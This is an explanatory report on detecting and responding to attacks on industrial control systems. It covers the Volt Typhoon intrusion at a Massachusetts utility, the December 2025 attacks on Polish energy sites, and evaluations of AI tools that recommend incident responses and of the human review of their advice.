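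To check for a shift in the input data, staff can compare each sensor's readings for the month with those from an earlier period in the same season and operating mode. They should look at the size of the change as well as the p-value, because with 50 sensors and a 5% significance threshold, about two or three will seem to have shifted by chance every month. Staff can trace many of the other shifts to maintenance, software updates or setpoint changes if they keep a log of these.

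The three measurements are most useful together:

| False alarms | Planted events detected | Input data | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | About the same | Shifted, and the log explains it | The plant has changed | Label a sample, update, and repeat the planted tests |
| About the same or fewer | Fewer | Any | An update or a higher threshold has made the detector less sensitive | Return to the previous version and investigate |
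| About the same | About the same | Shifted, with no explanation in the log | A faulty sensor, an unrecorded change or a slow attack | Check the sensor against an independent measurement before any update |

A detector that updates itself every hour may already treat the unexplained shift in the last row as normal. A site that uses one should therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier reference and compare each month's data with it.

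## Intrusions at a Massachusetts utility and at Polish energy sites

Unlike researchers who stage an attack on a testbed, investigators of a real intrusion have to work out when it began from whatever records the intruders did not erase. Two campaigns against energy companies have fairly full public accounts. In November 2023, the FBI told a small Massachusetts utility that intruders were on its network, about nine months after they got in. In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish energy sites. At one of them, security software used decoy files to halt a data-wiping program on more than 100 computers. No public account reports that machine learning detected either campaign.

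To compare these cases with the test results, it helps to ask what data would have shown the attack, whether any tool was collecting that data, whether the tool raised an alarm, and who or what responded.

### Nine months inside a Massachusetts utility

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serves two towns northwest of Boston. According to the American Public Power Association, its general manager, Nick Lawler, suspected a scam when the FBI called, because the utility generates no power and is not part of the bulk electric system. The caller said the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

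| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Intruders enter the network |
| May 2023 | Microsoft publicly describes Volt Typhoon |
| August to October 2023 | The utility installs network sensors (accounts of the date differ) |
| 17 November 2023 | The FBI calls, on the Friday of the week before Thanksgiving |
| 20 November 2023 | Federal agents arrive |
| Until about late December 2023 | Agents watch the intruders, with Lawler's permission |

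The February date comes from Dragos, the company that supplied the sensors. The intruders went unnoticed for between 262 and 289 days. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Dragos said they had been there for more than 300 days, and many later accounts repeat that figure as the time they went undetected. The 300 days probably include part of the month in which agents were already watching, because even 1 February to Thanksgiving Day is only 295 days.

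Records of logins and of connections between the utility's own computers would have shown them. It is less clear whether anyone was collecting such records before the FBI called. Lawler says the sensors had been in place for a month or two. CyberInsider dates them to August and adds that Dragos's threat-hunting service, in which specialists search the data for intruders, was not yet fully connected. But Robert Lee, Dragos's chief executive, told a U.S. House hearing in July 2025 that the utility installed the technology after the FBI's warning.

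In Lee's account, the sensors had no chance to discover the intruders first, while in Lawler's, they recorded the intruders for weeks and nobody acted. None of the accounts includes an alarm from before the call, and Dragos has not published which detection methods were running. In any case, the system was only partly installed, so the incident is a poor test of the product.

The sensors were useful once people knew there was something to look for. Dragos writes in its case study that its specialists found the intruders near the utility's OT, moving between computers through remote desktop sessions and Windows file sharing. Dragos published the study to promote its products, but Lawler also says the sensors showed when and where the intruders had been.

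Sources disagree about how close the intruders came to the equipment. In *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller*, Miller (2025) told a congressional commission that they had entered the OT systems. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-magazine article, divisions within the network kept them out. Lawler, however, describes a flat network in which anyone with an administrator's login could reach everything. The intruders did take information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

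People handled the entire response and deliberately delayed it. Federal agents wanted to study the intruders, so the network stayed exposed for about another month. A tool that automatically isolated the affected computers would have ended the surveillance. After the surveillance, the utility rebuilt its network for more than $50,000, according to Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*.

### Why the intruders looked like staff

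The intruders at Littleton installed no malware, so a detector that compared files with known malicious programs had nothing to match. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reported that they stole login details and posed as employees.

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, describes how the group usually works. The attackers enter through a flaw in a firewall or similar device and connect over the victim's VPN, the encrypted link that staff use to work remotely. They use an administrator's stolen login to open a remote desktop session on the domain controller, the server that checks every login on a Windows network. They then run a Windows backup command to copy the file that holds everyone's scrambled passwords, and try to unscramble them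 elsewhere.

The group uses the same VPN, remote desktop and backup command as administrators. In some cases it may even have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts. It then does very little. At one victim it probably copied the password file from three servers over four years, and at some victims it kept its access for at least five years. A detector would have to pick out a few such events among years of ordinary administration, and because they are so rare, it would also raise many false alarms.

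The combination of steps is more revealing than any single one. An analyst might accept an engineer's login from a new address, but not if the same account then opened a server the engineer never manages and made a copy that wasn't part of a scheduled backup. To notice this, a tool needs a record of which systems each person normally administers. WaterISAC's *People’s Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Volt Typhoon* (2023) advises water utilities to establish baselines for remote access and administrative actions and to look for outliers.

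At Littleton, such a baseline could have been wrong from the start, because the intruders arrived in February and the sensors in late summer or autumn. The training data would have included the intruders' activity, which is the problem Rimmer and colleagues warned of. A list of which addresses should communicate, written by people who know the network, avoids this problem, and a small utility can probably write most of it by hand. Littleton's supervising engineer, quoted in Dragos's case study, values being able to see which addresses should and shouldn't be communicating.

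### Damage at the Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team, covers all of these except the smaller heat and power plant, which has its own report.

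| Date (2025) | Site | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Large plant | Intruders reach the domain controller |
| Some weeks later | Large plant | Security software flags a likely theft of login details |
| Late July | Large plant | Intruders copy the whole database of accounts |
| 8 December | Farms | Attackers change settings on display computers |
| 18 December | Smaller plant | Attackers begin scanning the mobile network that leads to the plant |
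| 21 December | Smaller plant | Attackers scan the plant's internal network |
| 25 December | Farms and smaller plant | Attackers scan the farms' networks and connect to three of the plant's controllers |
| 29 December | All | Attackers destroy data and disable equipment |

The attackers attacked the unmanned substations that connect the farms to the grid. They mainly targeted the remote terminal units, which pass measurements and commands between a substation and the grid company. They loaded corrupted software onto some units, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They also reset communication devices and gave them unreachable addresses to slow repairs.

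The grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating, so a detector that examined only electrical output, not communications, would probably have found nothing unusual. CERT Polska concluded that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid, although a senior minister had spoken of coming "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people.

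Investigators later found evidence of the attack in the devices' own logs. On 8 December the attackers opened a path through the firewall of some display computers with a rule they named "Microsoft Update". On 25 December they scanned the network and tried logins at every farm that used one make of remote terminal unit. CERT Polska doesn't mention a monitoring tool or an alarm at the farms, but that does not prove there was none. The attackers reset every firewall to its factory settings, which erased much of the evidence.

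The attackers knew the default password for the display computers and wiped those that still used it. Where the installer had set a different password, the attackers' guesses failed and those computers were not wiped.

### Decoy files at the large heat and power plant

The large plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. This software runs on individual computers, records what programs do and can stop them. It raised an alarm months before the attack, when someone copied the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. The intruders later copied the whole account database in July. CERT Polska does not report whether anyone investigated the alarm, and it could not confirm that the same group returned in late 2025.

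On 29 December the attackers used the domain controller to distribute a data-wiping program to the plant's Windows computers. The antivirus software did not recognise the program, which belonged to no known malware family. Its internal date stamp was three days old, although attackers can forge such dates.

The EDR software instead caught it with decoy files, known as canaries, that it had placed on the computers. It reacted as soon as a program began to change them, which stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where the program was already running. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which paused for five seconds before deleting files and no longer shut the computer down. This version still overwrote files first, and it failed too.

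CERT Polska does not name the product or mention machine learning in it. Detecting changes to a decoy file doesn't require machine learning. Staff have no reason to edit the file, so a simple rule can treat any change as hostile with few false alarms. The rule is also safe to automate, because stopping one program on a computer is much easier to undo than stopping a turbine. But it works only once the destruction has begun, and by that point in this attack, the attackers had held administrator access long enough to steal data and study the network.

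It also covered only part of the attack. The attackers started one server from a separate copy of Linux and overwrote parts of its disks, presumably out of reach of software installed under Windows.

CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote much of the script the attackers used to destroy files at the manufacturer. It identifies no other use of AI in the campaign, by attackers or defenders.

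The attackers' identity is less certain than their actions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group associated with Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. The attack was formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026.

### A smaller plant that suspected its contractor

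At about 7:00 on the same morning, the steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated anyway. The agency needed more than three months to establish what had happened, and it published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

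The attackers had come from a wind farm. They went from its firewall to a mobile router on a private cellular network, which the grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's OT network.

The plant's logs contained at least eight days of warning signs. The attackers failed to log in to the plant's firewall and tried again three days later. On Sunday 21 December they scanned the internal network for industrial equipment. In one part of the network, they started with the address of the supervisory control system. The next day they tried remote desktop logins on two computers, and on Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens controllers. Investigators could reconstruct much of this from network equipment records,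 but CERT Polska reports no alarm.

A detector could plausibly have caught the scan. The controller was meant to communicate with the grid company, so there was no obvious reason for it to contact large parts of the plant's network on a Sunday. A fixed list of permitted connections would have been enough to detect it, and CERT Polska now recommends one, along with monitoring for unexpected traffic. However, staff might not have taken such an alarm seriously during maintenance.

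A detector that monitored the physical process would have helped much less. It could have reported at 7:00 that the turbine had stopped, but staff already knew that. They needed to know the cause, and the obvious explanation was wrong.

Staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. Customers never lost heat or electricity, but the reset erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers also remained in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to stop the restored controllers again. Acting quickly was defensible because homes needed heat in midwinter, but another operator considering the same fix should first ask whether there is time to copy the logs and cut off the intruder's access.

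Afterwards the attackers damaged the controller they had used as a gateway and reset the equipment at the wind farm. Investigators could recover the router's login records only because its older software kept them through a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

### Why incidents do not give a detection rate

The answers to the four questions differ widely between the sites:

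| | Littleton | Polish farms | Large plant | Smaller plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data would have shown the attack? | Logins and internal connections | Changed settings, scans and login attempts | Program activity and logins | Failed logins, scans and connections to controllers |
| Was a tool collecting them? | Probably, for the last one to three months | Devices kept logs; no monitoring tool reported | Yes | Yes, in network logs |
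| Did it raise an alarm? | None reported before the FBI's call | None reported | Yes, months earlier and during the attack | None reported |
| Who or what acted? | The FBI, then the utility and its helpers | Nobody before the damage, as far as is known | Software blocked the wiper; response to the earlier alarm unknown | Staff, after the turbine stopped |

The count of one detection in four is uncertain because it depends on what qualifies as a detection. The large plant is a success if any alarm counts, but largely a failure if the alarm has to lead to the intruders' removal before they steal the account database.

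A bigger problem is that calculating a detection rate requires the total number of attacks, including those nobody noticed. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that US officials have said any count of Volt Typhoon's victims is likely to be an underestimate. The incident at the smaller Polish plant might still be blamed on a contractor's mistake if the other attacks had happened in a different week. Lee told the House hearing that Dragos often finds unknown intrusions when it first monitors an OT network. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Littleton's experience fits his claim.

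Ordinary successes also go unreported, because a company has little reason to tell anyone when an analyst spots a scan on the first day and blocks it. Even victims of serious intrusions rarely speak publicly. Littleton was the only hacked utility willing to talk to CBS News.

Suppose attackers strike 100 sites and ten cases become public, three of them with an early alarm. The public cases suggest a detection rate of 30%, but the true rate depends on the other 90:

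| | If most other attacks are stopped quietly | If most other attacks go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Public cases with an early alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Public cases without one | 7 | 7 |
| Detected and stopped quietly | 60 | 10 |
| Never noticed | 30 | 80 |
| True detection rate | 63% | 13% |

The public record is the same in both columns, so it cannot show even whether 30% is too high or too low. It also contains no information about false alarms, because nobody publishes reports on them.

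Incident reports are more useful as material for tests. CERT Polska describes the attack on the smaller plant in eleven steps. An operator could add equivalent steps, such as a scan from a device that normally contacts only the grid company, to a copy of its own network recordings. It could then check whether its monitoring raises an alarm and whether anyone responds before the step that stops the turbine.

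## Software that recommends a response to an incident

When the turbine stopped at the smaller Polish heating plant, staff began recovery within about half an hour, and the reset they chose erased the controllers' logs. Some software now recommends how to respond to such incidents. Microsoft sells office security teams a system trained on what analysts did in past incidents. Researchers in Australia and Britain have built a planner that predicts the results of several actions and recommends the one that should lead to the quickest recovery. The published tests of both systems use office and server networks. Tests of similar software on industrial processes are recent and mostly use simulated plants.

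### What Microsoft's system learned from analysts

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a feature called guided response. Microsoft launched it in April 2024 within Defender, its product for monitoring company computers, accounts and email. Every 15 minutes, the system collects new alerts and groups related ones into incidents. For each incident, it can suggest a grade, show similar past incidents and recommend a way to contain the attack. The grade is true positive, false positive or benign positive (real but harmless activity, such as an authorised security test).

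Each week Microsoft trains two random forests on the grades and actions that customers' analysts recorded. One grades incidents and the other chooses actions. The inputs are 67 numerical features of each alert, along with its severity, its category, the product and detection rule that produced it, and the organisation it came from. PCA compresses all of these into about 40 numbers.

The system searches up to 180 days of the same organisation's history for similar incidents. It looks first for incidents in which the same detection rules raised alerts, then for incidents with similar features, and shows at most five. Microsoft's security researchers checked suggestions for 1,000 incidents and judged 94% of them relevant.

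In 2024, the system recommended only three kinds of action: containing a user account, isolating a machine and stopping a virtual machine. It shows a grade or an action only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set for 90% precision, so it makes no recommendation for many incidents.

| Task | Score on past data | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|
| Grading an incident | Precision 87%, recall 86% | 41% |
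| Choosing an action | Average F1 of 0.99 | 62% |

The model misses a fairly high share of attacks, which the grading score doesn't show. In one region's test set of 9,160 incidents, analysts graded 1,149 as attacks. The model classified 929 of these as attacks, 170 as benign and 50 as false alarms, so it missed 220, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib describe this kind of error as rare, at 2.4%, but that is its share of all incidents. The test set seems to include grades with too little confidence to pass the threshold, so customers probably see fewer of these errors.

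Microsoft trained and tested this model only on alerts for which an analyst had taken one of the three actions. The 0.99 for actions therefore measures how well the model picks the right action once someone has decided to act. It doesn't measure whether the model can tell when to act, although analysts take no action on most alerts. The score is also less impressive than it looks because, in the region with the 9,160 test incidents, software that always recommended containing an account would have matched 86% of the analysts' recorded actions.

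### Why agreeing with analysts is not the same as being right

Suppose analysts isolated a machine in each of 100 past incidents, but 20 of the machines were clean. If models are scored on how often they match the analysts' decisions, a model that copied the analysts would score 100% despite 20 needless recommendations, while a better model that left the clean machines alone would score 80%.

Microsoft has published more than a million graded incidents from its customers in a dataset called GUIDE. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, measured how much these grades depend on who assigned them. The uncertainty about an incident's grade is 1.50 bits, and knowing only which organisation it came from removes 1.03 bits. Some organisations gave every incident the same grade. Organisations also face different incidents, so grading habits can't explain all of this, but a model can evidently score well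 by learning each customer's habits. Microsoft included the organisation as an input so that the model could learn these habits. This makes the recommendations fit the way a team works, but if a team routinely dismisses a certain alarm, the model may recommend dismissing it even when an attacker has set it off.

Good advice can be scored as wrong if it comes before the defending team acts. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) compared a language model's advice with what a defending team did in three periods of five or six minutes. On average, the model recommended 89% of the team's actions, and 76% of its recommendations matched something the team did. In the first period, it also recommended disabling a user account and resetting a password. These counted as errors, although the team did both in the next period. Elsewhere the scoring was lenient, because it treated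 isolating the domain controller, the server that checks staff logins, as equivalent to restarting it. Staff can log in again soon after a restart, but perhaps not while the server is isolated.

The user feedback on guided response has the same weakness. Microsoft reports that 89% of the feedback was positive, based on whether analysts confirmed or dismissed a recommendation. A confirmation records the analyst's opinion before anyone has examined the isolated machine. If that opinion is wrong, the action presumably still enters the next week's training data as a correct example. Microsoft could get better evidence by having specialists examine a random sample of the isolated machines and some machines for which the system recommended nothing.

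### Guided response in 2026

The product has changed considerably since the paper. Microsoft's *Triage and investigate incidents with guided responses* lists four kinds of recommendation: how to grade the incident, how to contain it, what to investigate next and how to repair the affected devices or accounts. Each recommendation appears on a card with a reason, and an analyst decides whether to apply it. Customers can upload their own response guidelines for the software to follow.

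In 2024, guided response used the random forests and the search for similar incidents. Microsoft now says the wider Defender assistant uses large language models to make recommendations, so the 2024 scores may be a poor guide to the current product's performance. Microsoft has evaluated the assistant's outputs for fluency, coherence, consistency with the source data and similarity to experts' answers, using AI judges calibrated against human ratings, but it gives no scores. None of these measures tests whether a recommended action would have worked, and similarity to experts' answers is again only a measure of agreement. Microsoft tells customers that a qualified analyst should review recommendations before any containment.

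Independent evidence is limited. *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis* (Yusifbayli, 2025), a master's thesis from Tallinn, compared analysts' investigations of simulated incidents by hand and with Microsoft's assistant. The analysts were much faster with the assistant, but the study left out remediation, so it did not test recommended responses.

In Microsoft's own randomised trial, analysts new to the job were 73% more accurate about remediation steps when they used Security Copilot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. This appears to be a relative gain, so its value depends on the starting point. If analysts without the assistant were right 30% of the time, those with it would be right only about 52% of the time.

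### A planner that predicts what each action will achieve

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) present a planner that compares actions by how quickly each should lead to recovery. It uses a language model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. They trained the model further on 68,000 examples of incident information paired with correct answers. Before planning, the software looks up current information on the attack.

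The planner describes recovery by six conditions, each either met or not. Someone has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system against a repeat and restored services. To choose the next action, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes three actions.
2. For each action, the model predicts which conditions would then be met. It goes on proposing actions and predicting their results until all six conditions are met.
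3. The planner repeats this simulation three times for each action and averages the number of actions needed.
4. It recommends the action with the lowest average, updates the predicted conditions and starts again.

Suppose ransomware has infected a server, and the simulations give these results:

| Proposed action | Actions needed in three simulations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw that the server does not have | 8, 7, 8 | 7.7 |
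| Disconnect the server | 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 |
| Search the network for other infected machines | 7, 6, 7 | 6.7 |

The patch uses up a step without meeting any condition, so its simulations are longer, and the planner recommends disconnecting the server.

Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it leaves the expected number of remaining actions unchanged. This covers plausible advice that achieves nothing. Taken literally, it excludes advice that makes matters worse, because such advice changes that number. Their 2026 paper covers both kinds by counting any action that fails to reduce the expected time remaining, such as shutting down a component unrelated to the incident.

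### The bound on choosing a useless action

The planner can choose a useless action either because all its proposals are useless or because it misjudges which one is useful. The mathematical analysis treats these cases separately.

If each proposal has a probability h of being useless, and the proposals are independent, then the probability that all N are useless is hᴺ. Nobody knows h exactly, so Hammar and colleagues estimate it by checking L sample actions. The chance that the true h exceeds the estimate by ε or more is at most

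e^(−2ε²L).

Suppose 3 of 30 sample actions are useless, which gives an estimated rate of 10%. Setting the formula equal to 1% gives ε = 0.277, so the true rate h is below 0.377 with 99% confidence. With three proposals, the chance that all are useless is then at most 0.377³, or about 5.4%. If 30 of 300 samples were useless, the estimate would still be 10%, but the bound on that chance would fall to 0.7%. Generating more proposals also lowers the bound.

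This bound covers the planner's final choice only if the planner always picks a useful action when it has one. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will, given enough simulations, if

δ > 2 × η × J × (J′ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that a useful action saves on average. J is the longest expected recovery, and J′ is the longest that the model predicts. The prediction error, η, is the largest total difference between the model's probabilities for an action's possible results and the true probabilities.

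Suppose a useful action saves at least one step, and J and J′ are both ten. Then η must be below 1/(2 × 10 × 11), or about 0.0045. If an action contains an attack 90% of the time and the model predicts 91%, the model is one percentage point too high for success and one too low for failure, so η is already 0.02, more than four times the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the planner may still choose well with much worse predictions, but it would no longer have the guarantee.

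### When the predictions share the model's mistakes

The proposals are unlikely to be independent, because they all come from one model given the same logs. Suppose the model gets one incident in ten wrong, so that all its proposals for that incident are useless, and makes no mistakes in the other nine. On average, 10% of its proposals are useless. The formula then gives a 0.1% chance that all three proposals for an incident are useless, but the true chance is 10%, and asking for fifty proposals would not lower it.

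The predictions can repeat the mistake too. If the model locates the attacker on server A when the attacker is on server B, it will propose disconnecting A and predict that this contains the attack. Searching the other machines would find the attacker, but the simulations would show no benefit from it. Running a thousand simulations instead of three would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct the error, because every simulation starts with the attacker in the wrong location.

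In Hammar and colleagues' measurements, the share of useless actions fell roughly in a straight line as they added proposals, whereas the bound fell exponentially. They attribute the difference to running only three simulations per action. Shared mistakes would have a similar effect, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Liu and Wang's experiments offer more direct evidence, although they concern finding the cause of an alert rather than choosing a response. Their software keeps a list of possible causes and updates the probability of each after every check. This requires knowing how likely each result is under each cause. When they estimated these likelihoods by counting results in trial runs with known causes, a small language model reached a correct, supported verdict in every case. When they asked language models for the likelihoods instead, the success rate was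 between 7% and 38%. The test environment was simulated and had only eight causes, so the success rate with counted likelihoods would probably be below 100% in a real network. The difference between the two methods still suggests that a model's own predictions are a poor check on its advice.

### Results on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. An action that included unnecessary steps counted as two.

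| System | Actions to recover | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Planner without predictions | 20.9 | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

Predicting outcomes clearly helped, even with only three simulations. The comparison with general models matters less. The planner's advertised advantage of up to 22% is over o3, and its advantage over Gemini 2.5 is 17%. The difference between the planner and Gemini in failed recoveries is within the variation between runs, and much stronger general models have come out since.

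Hammar and colleagues scored the plans against a reference response they wrote for each incident, using the recorded timeline, the addresses involved and the type of attack. This is sounder than copying analysts' decisions, because the researchers knew what the attacker had done. But nobody carried out the planner's actions on the affected systems, so the test could not detect side effects that the reference responses do not consider. Hammar and colleagues recommend that, in most cases, people validate the actions before executing them.

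### Refusing to answer and testing on a copy

The 2025 planner always recommends an action. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a version that can recommend no action. The model again proposes three actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ too much, the software recommends none of them and seeks outside feedback, for example from an expert or by trying a proposed action in a digital twin (a working copy of the system). It then proposes new actions.

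The measure of agreement is

λ = exp(−0.9 × the average squared difference from the mean),

and the software abstains if λ is 0.9 or lower. Three predictions of six steps give λ = 1. Predictions of six, six and seven give an average squared difference of 0.22 and λ = 0.82, so a disagreement of one step is enough for it to abstain.

Hammar and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold from 100 sets of proposals in which the selected action was useless. They prove that if new cases come from the same distribution, at most 5% of such sets will pass the check. The share of useless actions among those the check approves can be higher or lower than 5%. Suppose the check approves half of all useful actions. If 20 of 100 proposed actions are useless, it approves up to one useless action and 40 useful ones, so at most about 2% of its recommendations are useless. If 80 are useless, it approves up to four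 useless actions and ten useful ones, so the share can reach about 29%. The software also tries again after each refusal, which gives useless actions several chances to pass.

On the same 25 incidents, this version needed 12.0 actions on average. Abstaining cut the share of useless actions from 6% to 2%. The software asked for feedback 2.2 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained why an action would or would not work, which is a large advantage if the general models received no such help. To provide this feedback, a real security team would need an accurate copy of its network or an expert on call.

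Three proposals based on the same mistake may agree and pass. A digital twin, a copy of the system, can catch some of these mistakes because it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), which Hammar co-wrote, tests commands in such a copy and reports a recovery rate of about 90% in three attack scenarios on a testbed. Its main remaining problem is that the language model misjudges the attacker's tactics, so a command can run flawlessly in the copy but address the wrong attack. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) therefore also replays the suspected attack in the copy to correct the model's account of what happened.

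### Language-model advice on a simulated chemical plant

An AI model can diagnose an incident correctly and still recommend an unusable response. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) found this in tests on online services made up of many small programs. Of the invalid responses, 29.7% proposed a plausible operation in a plan that did not meet the requirements, while only 1.1% were empty or proposed no action.

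In a plant, the physical process also limits which responses can work. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that the cooling system cannot reach because it is already running at full capacity. A rule that checks only whether the target is within the permitted range would approve it, but a simulation would show that the temperature never reaches the target.

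Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested language models that give such advice when software carries it out. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. Each of the 20 scenarios had one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. The model could start a spare pump, change a target, reduce production or request a few auxiliary operations, but it could not bypass the 11 automatic safety functions. Without the model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

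The researchers compared five ways of checking the advice. The simplest confirmed only that the plant could accept the command. The second asked the language model to judge its own proposal. The third ran each proposal for 30 minutes in a simulated copy of the plant. The fourth used fixed rules to check the cited evidence, the hazard, the model's authority and the operating procedure. The fifth combined these rules with a simulation.

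The smallest of the four models, Llama 3.2 3B, showed how much the choice of check can matter:

| Check on Llama's advice | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only whether the command was executable | 13 |
| The same model as judge | 15 |
| Fixed rules | 7 |

The judge did not help and may have done harm, although a difference of two scenarios could be due to chance. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a model reviewing its own proposal may repeat its errors. A judge can also do damage by rejecting good advice, which lets the fault continue. With the other three models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B), the plant stopped in five to eight scenarios when the software checked the advice. All four models are small, and the strongest current models might do better.

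These counts don't measure how often the advice was unsafe. A protective shutdown is expensive but usually safe, and it may have been the only remedy for some faults. In four scenarios in which the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could restore operation. A tool that always recommended a single corrective action would have given infeasible advice in all four, which made up a fifth of the test. The model could issue up to three commands at once, so a combination of actions might have worked.

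The test was also easier than responding to a real cyberattack in two ways. First, the simulation used to check the advice was an exact copy of the plant, whereas an operator's model of a real plant always has errors. Second, the faults were accidental, and the fixed rules trusted current measurements. An attacker who falsified the pressure reading could get a bad action past the rules, and the simulation would also be wrong if it started from that reading.

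*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) develops the fixed rules into a general test. An action that fails any of the main checks is ineligible, however good the diagnosis or the rest of the advice. When the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, the correct answer may be to wait, verify a reading or call someone more senior. A benchmark that gives credit only for corrective actions would lead developers to build tools that never give such answers. So far, ADMITBench covers only a reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues do not present it as evidence that any tool is ready for use.

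*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested whether language models could find efficient ways to run a power grid within its physical limits. It concludes that their outputs are not yet reliable enough to support decisions.

### What an operator can and cannot undo

If an office security tool isolates a clean laptop, the user loses perhaps an afternoon's work before a technician reconnects it. Microsoft can therefore recommend isolation routinely, although isolating an important server can still be disruptive.

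Reconnecting a device in a plant may not undo the effects of isolating it. Suppose a tank is 80% full and its level is rising by two percentage points a minute. A tool recommends isolating the computer that displays the level and sends commands to the pump, and a security analyst agrees. The pump keeps running, and the tank overflows ten minutes later unless a separate protection stops it. Reconnecting the computer after fifteen minutes restores its network connection, but the water has already spilled.

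Hammar and colleagues' example plan for a ransomware infection would need similar care. It begins by unplugging the infected server and later has staff wipe it and replace Windows XP on every server. This is reasonable for the office network in the dataset, but in a plant, unplugging the server could leave staff unable to see the process, and the control software might not run on a newer system. The planner's six conditions include restored services but do not cover pressures, levels or temperatures during the recovery. Hammar and colleagues note that engineers can add constraints, such as keeping a service available. However, their published tests score recovery mainly by the number of actions, so two plans with six actions each could get the same score even if one caused flooding in the plant.

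The hydropower tool has two fixed corrections, but a tool that composes its own recommendations may not find a safe one, so it needs a tested fallback. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes software that simulates each proposed action before sending any command and hands control to the safety system if it finds no safe plan in time. This fallback works only if the safety system can still act on correct measurements, so an operator would need to know that the attacker has not reached that system.

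Stopping the attacker may not be enough to bring a plant back under control. *RISK* (2026) identifies ten attack scenarios on manufacturing, chemical and water-treatment testbeds in which the attacker's interference ended as soon as it was detected. By then, the process had reached a state from which the plant's existing recovery procedure could not finish safely, or at all. In these cases, an operator who received a correct recommendation to isolate the attacker would still need another way to control the process.

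## How people judge alarms and machine advice

Microsoft tells customers that a qualified analyst should review its recommendations before any containment, and Hammar and colleagues want people to validate most of their planner's actions. Both expect the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors and miss many, depending on what they can see and how long they have to look. They can't catch an attack the tool missed unless they examine data that raised no alarm.

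### What analysts mean by a false positive

Many companies send their alarms to a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who monitor networks for one or more organisations. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 18 agreed that automated systems can't handle detection and first analysis alone.

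The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another judged 50 in every 200 to be legitimate.

Part of the disagreement is over what "false alarm" means. Some interviewees used the term only when nothing relevant to security had happened. They used "benign trigger" when the tool had correctly found what it was designed to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, one tool kept accurately reporting outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of the supposed false positives, although this also rests on interviews rather than a count.

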